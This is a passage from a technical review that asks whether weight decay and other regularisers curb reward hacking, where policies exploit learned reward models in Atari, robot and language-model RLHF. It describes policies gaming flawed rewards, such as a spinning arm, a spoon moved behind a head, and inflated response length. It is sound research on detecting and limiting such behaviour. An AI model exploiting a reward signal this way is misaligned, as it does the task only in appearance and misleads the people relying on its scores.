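Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a fixed standard deviation before using it, so the weight-decay penalty could not have helped merely by shrinking the reward.

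### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained policies on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, collecting comparisons as the policy improved. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch, to test what happens when the reward model is no longer corrected.

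These reward models were heavily regularised. They were trained with an L2 penalty on the weights, dropout, random noise on the input images, a penalty on the square of the predicted reward, and an assumption that 10% of the preference labels were random. The training comparisons also came from a whole successful training run, so they covered both good and bad play.

Ibarz and colleagues found that a frozen reward model did not do significantly better on any game than one that was still learning, although a finished model ought to make the task easier. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and it happened with the L2 penalty in place. With continuing comparisons, they saw only temporary episodes of over-optimisation, mostly when the labels were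 noisy.

This problem occurred even in games where the reward model fit the comparisons well. The lowest loss a reward model can reach depends on how many comparisons are ties, because even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 on each tie. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the models came fairly close to that minimum. On Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times the minimum because the model could not distinguish clips whose scores differed by a single point. Policies still learned to play Enduro at a superhuman level.

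Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation of learned rewards partly to timing. Their learned rewards closely matched the true score over 1,000 steps but matched it less closely over 25, and a policy can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the model also rewards standing next to a key, a policy might get more reward by waiting there than by picking the key up.

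Limiting how steeply the learned reward can change with the image could make this error worse, because picking up a key changes the true reward abruptly but barely changes the image. In explaining why another technique failed, Ibarz and colleagues raise the related possibility that the reward is not very continuous in the visual features.

The experiment included no reward model trained without the L2 penalty. It therefore shows that the penalty was not sufficient, but the penalty might still have reduced the damage.

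### Accurate reward models that produced bad policies

Tien and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out the usual explanations for a bad learned reward, such as too little data or overfitting to noise. Their three main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

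For each task they trained a good policy on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. This gave 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. Comparing every pair by true reward produced 52,326 error-free comparisons. They fitted a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for ten passes through the data. The weight decay coefficient, tuned on validation data, was 0.0001. The final test used 1,770 comparisons among 60 new trajectories.

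The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward. Each pair of figures lists the learned-reward policy's result first, and the policy results are averages over three seeds.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 / 0.827 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 / 0.990 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
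| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 / 0.970 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column is the most informative because it shows that the optimiser worked and the learned reward was wrong. Policies trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the policies that actually did the task. They would have scored badly on it if reinforcement learning had failed to find good behaviour.

Accuracy on the training comparisons was 0.954, 0.987 and 0.954, so the reward models did almost as well on new comparisons as on old ones, and slightly better on Reacher. This was therefore not the usual kind of overfitting. People normally use weight decay to narrow the gap between training and test performance, and that gap was already very small here.

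The accuracy figures are also easier to achieve than they seem. If the 60 test trajectories were spread evenly over the six noise levels, about 85% of the comparisons would be between different levels, where the less random trajectory is usually better. A reward model can get most of these right by recognising competent movement, even if it would misjudge behaviour that none of the trajectories contain.

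### A spoon behind the head and a spinning arm

In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every trajectory. On that side of the face, the signed difference between spoon and mouth rises and falls with the distance between them, so the reward model could use the difference in place of the distance.

Tien and colleagues checked this by measuring how the learned reward responded to a small change in each input at each moment. For a correct reward, the response to the spoon's position should change sign once the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward's response stayed nearly constant, so the policy earned more reward by moving the spoon towards the head and then behind it. Limiting the slope does not help here, as in the earlier example with $-|x|$.

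The Reacher error came from an irrelevant input. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort the joints use. But the network also received the joints' angular velocities, and high velocity happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training data. The learned reward therefore rose a little with speed. The policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds far beyond those in the data. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it scored a spinning folded arm above both.

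A small slope in the learned reward can do this much damage because the policy controls how far it moves in that direction. Suppose the reward falls by 0.9 per unit of distance from the target and rises by 0.02 per unit of speed. If speeds in the data vary by about 5, speed changes the reward by only 0.1, which would barely affect the training loss. A speed of 100 adds 2 to the reward, while staying 0.3 away from the target subtracts only 0.27. This reward is 1-Lipschitz, so spectral normalisation would not rule it out. Weight decay helps only if it shrinks the slope along speed much faster than the slope along distance, and the correlation between speed and distance in the data makes that harder.

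Deleting the irrelevant inputs worked much better. Performance on Reacher improved drastically, almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. The same change did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the task depends on.

### More data, noisy labels and fresh comparisons

Larger datasets helped unevenly. Feeding's success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. Reacher's rose from 0.040 to 0.100, and Itch Scratching's never exceeded 0.013. The HalfCheetah running task was an exception, because the learned reward no longer overrated the bad policy with the two larger datasets. The task's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

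Tien and colleagues simulated a person who chooses at random between close alternatives, which mislabelled just under 3% of comparisons. Policy performance dropped sharply, even though held-out accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than others with 0.985. Limiting the weights should reduce the influence of a few wrong labels, so this result is discouraging for weight decay at the strength they used. A stronger setting might have worked better.

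They also tried to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. A discriminator estimated how far the policy's behaviour had moved from that data, and they subtracted the estimate from the reward. None of the penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. Like the reward model, the discriminator was frozen, and the policy seems to have exploited errors in both.

More surprisingly, fresh comparisons did not solve the problem. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten new trajectories from the current policy, compared them with the existing ones and with each other, and continued training both networks. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. This conflicts with the Atari results, where continuing to collect comparisons prevented lasting exploitation. The experiments differed in their tasks, how they trained the policies and how they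 updated the reward model, so the cause is unclear.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) looked for comparisons that rule out the wrong explanation. They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading cues. In one kind of task, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples settle when the agent stops moving. Successful trajectories end with the agent standing on the goal, so calm water looks like success.

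The method picks the trajectory expected to reveal most about the network's weights, then places it in a complete ranking, which compares it with every earlier trajectory. On a task with a strip of lava to cross, average return over five seeds rose from 8.7 to 17.7, and the standard deviation fell from 12.8 to 2.0. The gains on other tasks were smaller, and the statistical evidence is modest.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how many seeds learned the wrong goal. Under the ordinary method, some runs learned the right reward and others the misleading one, despite identical settings. Regularisation might therefore help, because when two rewards fit the comparisons about equally well, even a mild bias towards one could determine which is learned. But favouring small weights won't necessarily favour the right reward, since calm water may well be simpler to detect than arrival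 at the goal.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) supplements preferences with the reasons behind them. People say in words why they prefer a trajectory, and training aligns the network's internal representation of the trajectory with that reason. The paper reports much less reliance on misleading cues than with existing methods.

### Larger networks and the EPIC distance

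Researchers can restrict a reward model by limiting its weights or by using a smaller network. Tien and colleagues varied the network's size and judged the results with EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. EPIC measures the distance between reward functions without training a policy on each.

EPIC first adjusts both rewards to remove differences that cannot affect which policy is best. One such difference is a constant added to every reward. Another is potential-based shaping, which pays a bonus for moving to a state and takes it back when the policy leaves. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of behaviour, and converts it into a distance:

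$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if one reward is a positive multiple of the other, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. The distance ignores scale, so a regulariser cannot improve it by scaling down every reward.

The result depends on which behaviour the calculation uses. Tien and colleagues computed each distance twice, once on behaviour from the reward model's training data and once on behaviour that policies produced during reinforcement learning. The correlations below follow from the formula.

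| Hidden layers | Distance on training data | Correlation | Distance on policy's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |
| 256, 256, 256 | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |

The larger network matched the true reward better than the smaller one where it had data, but worse where the policy went, and its reward there had essentially no correlation with the true reward. The smaller network was also poor there, but its reward still carried some information. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out performance would probably pick the larger one.

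This case does not fit Gao and colleagues' suggestion that held-out loss predicts how well a reward model withstands optimisation. If a smaller network extrapolates better because it can represent fewer complicated functions, weight decay might have a similar effect.

That is only an analogy, because a network's size does not determine how large its weights are or how smooth its function is. Size also had no consistent effect on the policies. With the largest dataset, performance on Feeding improved steadily as the reward model grew, while on Reacher larger models first helped and then did worse than the smallest one. With the smallest dataset, extra capacity generally hurt.

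Tien and colleagues tuned the training settings for each size of model and dataset, and report no policy trained on a reward model without weight decay. Their results show that policies can severely exploit a reward model whose weight decay was chosen by validation performance, but not whether exploitation would have been worse with the coefficient at zero or milder at 100 times the tuned value.

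### On/off tests from 2021 to 2026

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) released a set of walking and manipulation tasks with simulated people who make various kinds of mistake. Two leading preference-learning methods often performed poorly when the simulated person gave wrong answers, and label smoothing did not help. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues suggested studying L2 regularisation and weight decay in future work.

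No preference-learning experiment in games or simulated robotics from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the policies that result from training the same reward model with and without weight decay. The closest recent tests compare training with and without other penalties.

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) learns a score for whole trajectories from comparisons and then divides it into rewards for individual steps. Without a penalty on their size, the scores grew uncontrollably, training became unstable and the policies got worse. Such growth is a risk when learning from comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry loss always falls a little when the preferred trajectory's score lead widens. Weight decay would also restrain the growth, but so would a simple limit on the output.

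*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to correct an existing reward function, with two extra terms in the loss to regularise the correction. Removing both terms made training less stable and lowered the true return. Removing just one made results worse only in a pandemic-control task and a glucose-monitoring task, and the term that mattered more differed between the two.

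Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, come nearer to the question because they froze the reward model before training the policy. A simulated off-road robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People compared 350 pairs of trajectories, and a network with one hidden layer learned to score each step. For a clip of $T$ steps, the penalty was

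$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat r(x_t)^2 + \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t \big(\hat r(x_{t+1})-\hat r(x_t)\big)^2,$$

where $x_t$ describes the robot's situation at step $t$.

The first term discourages large rewards and the second discourages sudden changes between steps. Suppose two reward models give a four-step clip the rewards 0, 3, 0, 3 and 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5. Without discounting, both total 6, so the comparison loss cannot distinguish them. The penalty is 13.5 for the first and 2.25 for the second. The penalty therefore selects among rewards that fit the comparisons equally well, much as weight decay might.

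The policy was trained on the simulator's task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three people then judged the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Weight on learned reward | Penalty | Success (%) | Obstacle clearance | Preferred by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 66.7 ± 4.7 | 1.82 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | yes | 75.0 ± 2.4 | 1.80 | 68.3 |
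| 0.2 | no | 65.0 ± 2.4 | 1.78 | 23.1 |
| 0.2 | yes | 81.7 ± 7.1 | 2.05 | 81.8 |

Doubling the weight on the learned reward made people like the policy less when the reward was unpenalised and more when it was penalised. We would expect this if the penalty had removed errors that the policy could exploit. Nayak and colleagues normalised the learned reward before adding it to the task reward, so a smaller scale alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

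The study is still small, covering one task with 30 test runs per method and three judges. When the reward model also learned people's stated reasons, adding the penalty raised success by five percentage points at both weights, less than the gain in the table. The penalty applies only along recorded trajectories, so, like a gradient penalty, it does not restrict the slope elsewhere. Nayak and colleagues do not report how much learned reward each policy earned, so the penalty may have helped by making the reward easier to learn from rather than harder to exploit.

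## Studies of language-model reward models

Three people could judge the robot trajectories in Nayak and colleagues' study, but measuring over-optimisation in a language model requires judging thousands of responses at many points in training. Most experimenters therefore use another model as the judge instead of people.

### Gold models and AI judges

The usual method is Gao and colleagues' gold-model set-up, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the training comparisons. Because the gold model can score any response, experimenters can plot its score alongside the learned reward throughout training and see where the two diverge.

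A gold model is itself a learned reward model and has errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as its gold model, but *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model as an example of an ordinary reward model that needs improving. As in Christiano and colleagues' ablation, the gold model's labels also lack the random mistakes that a regulariser should help most against.

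The main alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model which of two responses is better. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) checked one such judge against two human annotators on 200 comparisons. The annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time and with the judge about 75% of the time. That is reassuring, but the responses came from policies trained with the method that worked best, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge handles badly over-optimised text.

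### The scoring layer

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its output layer, which predicts the next token, with one that gives a single number. If $h$ is the network's final hidden state for a prompt and response, and $w$ is the new layer's weights, the reward is

$$r = w\cdot h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi, \qquad |r| \le \|w\|\,\|h\|,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors.

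Decaying $w$ reduces only the first factor. If the network doubles the magnitude of its hidden states, halving $w$ leaves the scores unchanged.

In practice $w$ hardly changes. Hong and colleagues trained reward models from four language models, with four random seeds each, and the length of $w$ ended between about 0.98 and 1.005. The length starts near 1 because of how developers initialise $w$. Hong and colleagues attribute its stability to the gradient, which is small early in training, when the two responses' hidden states are close together, and again later, when the model already orders most pairs correctly.

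The low learning rate may be a simpler explanation for why $w$ does not grow. The 3-billion-parameter models trained for 400 steps (51,200 comparisons in batches of 128) at a learning rate of at most 0.000003. Under Adam, each weight could move by roughly 0.0012 at most, compared with a typical starting size of 0.02. Under either explanation, weight decay on this layer has no growth to prevent.

The bound is also very loose. For the larger Qwen model, the average lengths of $h$ ranged from about 174 to 186, so the bound allows a score of about 180. During training, policies earned scores between about 1 and 3 from this model. At a score of 3, $h$ is almost perpendicular to $w$, and turning it by less than five degrees would raise the score to 18. A policy can therefore reach greatly exaggerated scores without changing the length of either vector.

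### Hidden-state norms and a penalty on the batch

Hong and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the spread in the length of the hidden state $h$. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the scores of the preferred and rejected responses apart. Since $w$ stays the same length, the network widens the gap by moving the hidden states of the two responses further apart. They found that this distance and its variance grew throughout training, and argue that the resulting overconfidence makes the model perform worse on unfamiliar responses.

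Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch. For a batch of $B$ comparisons, with $r_{i,w}$ and $r_{i,l}$ the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $i$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(r_{i,w}+r_{i,l})\right)^2.$$

They tested it with ArmoRM as the gold model. The training responses came from 17 language models, and the tests varied what was new:

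- **In-domain:** familiar prompts, with further responses from the same 17 models
- **Prompt-disjoint:** new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models
- **Response-disjoint:** familiar prompts, with responses from four new models
- **Mutual-disjoint:** new prompts and the four new models

They compared BSR with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and three variants. The hinge loss stops decreasing once the gap between the preferred score $r_w$ and the rejected score $r_l$ reaches a fixed size. BT-Norm divides the gap by $\sqrt{r_w^2+r_l^2}$, so only the relative sizes of the scores matter. BT-DR adds terms that push preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which should make overconfidence worse. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first column is accuracy, and the others are Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share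 in the wrong order.

| Loss | In-domain | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.850 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| BT-Norm | 0.827 | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| BT-DR | 0.845 | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| BSR | 0.854 | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

Converting τ to accuracy makes the columns comparable. A τ of 0.705 means about 85% of pairs in the right order, so new prompts cost the plain model nothing. New response models reduced its accuracy to about 80%. This matters for over-optimisation because a policy in training is, in effect, a new response model. (The four new models may also have written responses that were closer in quality, which would make the comparisons harder for any reward model.)

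BSR scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, but its advantage was small. On the test where everything was new, it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.4% to 80.5% for this model, and by less than 0.1 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model. Moving from a 1-billion to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved τ on the same test by about 0.10, roughly five times as much as adding BSR to the 3-billion model.

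None of the alternatives limits the weights or their spectral norms. The closest is BT-Norm, which came last in all 16 combinations. This result is weak evidence against spectral normalisation, because BT-Norm gives scores of 10 and −10 the same loss as 0.1 and −0.1 and so does not limit the size of the scores, whereas spectral normalisation makes it hard for the network to produce large ones.

### What the batch penalty does

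Hong and colleagues say that BSR penalises each response in proportion to its own score, which would restrain outliers. The published derivation contains a mistake. Writing $\bar r$ for the batch average, the penalty is $\lambda\bar r^2$, and its gradient with respect to any one hidden state is

$$\frac{\lambda\,\bar r}{B}\,w.$$

Their formula uses the individual score where it should use $\bar r$. The correct gradient is the same for every response in the batch, so it moves all scores up or down together. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 receives no penalty, and the penalty does not directly restrain the gap within a pair.

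The scores during policy training fit this interpretation. They ranged from about 1 to 3 under the plain model and from about −0.75 to 1 under BSR, so the penalty moved the scores towards zero but left their range nearly as wide.

A shift in the overall level of the scores could not have helped the policy directly. Hong and colleagues trained it with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to every score cancels out. Yet the policy's gold score kept rising under BSR, while under the plain model it levelled off in the second half of training. BSR must therefore have changed what the reward model learned, perhaps by stopping the network from using its updates on drift that the Bradley-Terry loss ignores. The narrower spread of hidden-state lengths could be a side effect, since at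 a fixed angle, changing the length of $h$ from 174 to 186 raises a score of 3 only to 3.2.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, raising BSR's λ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving overall accuracy at 70%. This change may be worthwhile, because earlier work found that accuracy on the hard pairs, but not the easy ones, predicts the trained policy's quality. A policy trained with λ = 0.001 wrote answers averaging 1,337 in length, compared with 2,180 for the plain model, and its length-adjusted win rate was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. However, the plain model here was the released Skywork model, trained by others, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

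### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a few greatly exaggerated scores can do more damage than many small errors, even when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Their proof applies to rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

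Suppose that under the reference policy a response scores at least $M$ with probability $p = e^{-\sqrt{M}}$. A new policy gives such responses a share $\varepsilon$ of its output and otherwise behaves as before. The average learned reward rises by about $\varepsilon M$, and the KL divergence is

$$\varepsilon\log\frac{\varepsilon}{p} + (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}.$$

The first four columns below show several ways to gain 100 points of average reward. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2 of the new policy $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_0$, $\log\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_0(y)$.

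| Score $M$ | Share of output | Average gain | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.94 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.10 | 982 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.01 | 9,972 |

The same gain requires less KL divergence as the policy moves to rarer and more exaggerated responses. If the exaggeration is unrelated to quality, the true reward does not improve. With normally distributed scores, the KL divergence required rises instead, because $p$ is about $e^{-M^2/2}$ and a gain of one point requires a divergence of about $M/2$.

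Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so the theorem describes a risk more than an observed failure. The over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured does not require heavy tails.

The Rényi divergence gives far more weight to responses whose probability has multiplied, so the same trick becomes more expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting it keeps the possible gain in learned reward finite. Their result covers tails of the form

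$$P(|X|\ge t) \le 2\exp\!\big(-(t/K)^\theta\big),$$

where $\theta = 2$ resembles a normal distribution and $\theta < 1$ is heavy-tailed. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to fool the reward model, the Rényi penalty kept the learned reward closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did.

Shrinking a reward model's weights does not make a heavy-tailed score distribution light-tailed. Dividing every score by $c$ divides $K$ by $c$ but leaves $\theta$ unchanged. Capping the score would remove the tail, but the cap has to be low, since a cap of 180 does little when ordinary scores are around 3.

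### Bounding the score

Limiting a function's slope and limiting its output are different restrictions. A 1-Lipschitz reward can rise forever, and a reward between 0 and 1 can jump from one to the other over any distance. Fu and colleagues tested the second restriction. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), passes the reward model's score through a sigmoid function before the policy sees it:

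$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference. Going from level with the reference to one point ahead earns an extra 0.23, while going from five points ahead to six earns 0.004.

They compared PAR with seven other methods, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three of these change the reward model:

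- WARM averages the weights of five reward models.
- ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one output to follow length and another to ignore it, then uses only the second.
- "Reg" adds an L2 term with a coefficient of 0.005 to the reward model's loss.

The others transform the score. The table shows each policy after one pass through the data. An AI judge compared each policy's responses with the starting model's to produce a length-adjusted win rate. It also graded the policy's responses on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

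| Method | Win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| No mitigation | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Reg (L2 term) | 0.0 | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| ODIN | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Standardised score | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped score | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
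| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

With no mitigation, the learned reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed, a clear case of over-optimisation. The L2 term did not prevent this. The L2 result is the closest thing here to a test of weight regularisation, but Fu and colleagues do not say whether the term penalises the weights or the scores, and they report only one coefficient.

Clipping also bounds the score, but it failed completely, possibly because Fu and colleagues clipped to within one standard deviation of a running average. As the policy's scores rise, the average and the upper limit rise too, so the policy can keep increasing its score.

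ODIN penalises overlap between its two outputs, and it normalises their weights so that training cannot reduce the overlap just by shrinking the weights. This normalisation does not limit how steeply the score changes with the text. In this comparison, ODIN's policy produced the longest answers.

Some of PAR's advantage may come from a stronger effective KL penalty, since compressing the reward has the same effect as raising the penalty. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 when the policy is level with the reference and about 0.045 when it is three points ahead, so Fu and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.02 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. In a separate test without PAR, they found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the win rate.

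Bounded rewards also make the value function easier to learn. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value network, and this suggests that part of the benefit is steadier training. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. On another dataset, unmodified training collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but not with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where PAR made little difference.

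### Ensembles and hidden-state methods

In WARM, averaging the weights of five reward models raised the win rate from 0.1% to 60.7%, in the same experiment where the L2 term gave no improvement. Ensembles that keep the models separate can also have large effects. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a gold model to test ensembles that scored each response cautiously when their members disagreed. When the policy generated many responses and kept the highest-scoring one, these ensembles almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that some exploitation remained, because an ensemble cannot correct errors that all its members make.

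Other methods act on $h$. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps training the network to generate text while it learns to score responses, so that the hidden states retain what the language model had already learned. Fu and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, so its effect is hard to compare with WARM's.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward lay far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's compressed internal representation. Miao and colleagues penalise the policy for this distance, measured relative to how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction.

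In the extrapolation bound $e + (\hat L + L)\,d$, limiting the reward model's weights reduces $\hat L$, the steepness of the learned reward. Miao and colleagues' penalty instead reduces $d$, the distance from familiar behaviour. This helps even if $L$, the steepness of the true reward, is large, but it also discourages good responses that are unusual.

A smoothness penalty can also target particular changes to the text. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. This made the model more robust to other kinds of rewording, except on safety questions, which its training data did not explicitly cover. An AI judge also preferred outputs that were selected with the regularised model or came from a language model trained with it. Unlike a limit on every layer's spectral norm, this penalty allows the reward to change sharply when one word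 changes the meaning.

### Regularising the policy's training

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves the reward model alone and steers the policy away from places where the learned reward is steep. It maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the policy's weights, $J$ is its expected learned reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a tiny trial step along it, and computes the gradient again. This raises the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor next to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate responses.

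The penalty favours policies with a small gradient, meaning that their reward barely changes when their weights do. Under some assumptions, the reward then also changes little between similar responses. If the true reward is smooth, the learned reward should be more accurate where it changes little, because the paper proves a lower bound on the accuracy lost to excess steepness.

The paper tested the last step by measuring the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses, with labels from the gold model. The loss rose and fell with the size of the policy's gradient. With a strong penalty, it fell below its value at the start of training. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately.

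The penalty also produced better policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by an AI. "Reference resets" means that the KL penalty periodically switches to measuring distance from a recent copy of the policy.

| Method | 0.5B model (%) | 1.5B model (%) | 3B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
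| No regularisation of the policy | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets and KL penalty | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

In three repetitions of the whole process with the 1.5B model, the gradient penalty's advantage was largest when the reward model was least accurate. The paper acknowledges that the method still has the weakness of any smoothness argument. If the learned reward has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, the penalty could lead the policy there.

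### Weight decay in these experiments

According to the paper, the reward models behind that table were trained using AdamW "with weight decay", with the code and settings from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024). Neither paper gives the coefficient. Huang and colleagues list only AdamW's $\epsilon$ and a learning rate of 0.000003. PyTorch, the library they used, defaults to 0.01 for AdamW, so that is a reasonable guess.

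The evidence that policies exploited these reward models is indirect. Without restraint on the policy, the smallest model gained nothing from training and the middle one gained about a point in win rate, although the reward models were good enough to support larger gains. That suggests exploitation, but the win rates come from checkpoints chosen by early stopping, so they cannot show a decline. The paper's clearest example of learned reward rising while true reward fell involves an AI judge that graded mathematics answers, where a 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. That judge was an ordinary language model, not one of the reward models trained with weight decay.

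Even a much larger coefficient would have made little difference. For the paper's summarisation experiments, one pass through 278,496 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 4,350 steps. The learning rate falls gradually to zero, so it averages about 0.0000015. With λ = 0.01, the total shrinkage of an otherwise unchanged weight is

$$4350 \times 0.0000015 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000065,$$

or less than a hundredth of one per cent. Shrinking the weights by 10% would take a λ of about 16. Weight decay at the usual strength is therefore almost inactive when a reward model trains briefly at a low learning rate, and its presence in a list of settings says little about whether the method works.

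Strong decay would also erase some of what a language-model reward model has learned, because it pulls the weights towards zero. Unlike a robot's reward network, the model starts from trained weights rather than random ones. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) adds a reward output to a language model that must still generate text, and it penalises distance from the fine-tuned starting weights instead. Such a penalty has the form $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ rather than $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point. This preserves the model's abilities, but also any steepness it already had.

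None of these studies tests weight decay or spectral normalisation by training the same reward model with and without it and then optimising a policy against each version. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) searches over learning rates and other settings but fixes the weight decay coefficient at 0.00001. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) lists a coefficient of 0.1 and tests no alternatives. A direct test may exist elsewhere in the literature, but the best-known remedies for over-optimisation in language models do not rely on either method.

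The gold-model method would suit such a test. Experimenters could train reward models with λ from 0 to about 100, add versions with a spectrally normalised scoring layer or a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and freeze them all. They would then need to compare gold scores at equal KL divergence.

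## How decay coefficients are chosen

No formula gives the right λ for a neural network in advance, so developers try several values and keep the one that scores best. Published tuning records show which values they tried and how they scored them. The score matters as much as the values tried, because the λ that produces the reward model best at predicting human comparisons may not produce the one that best withstands optimisation.

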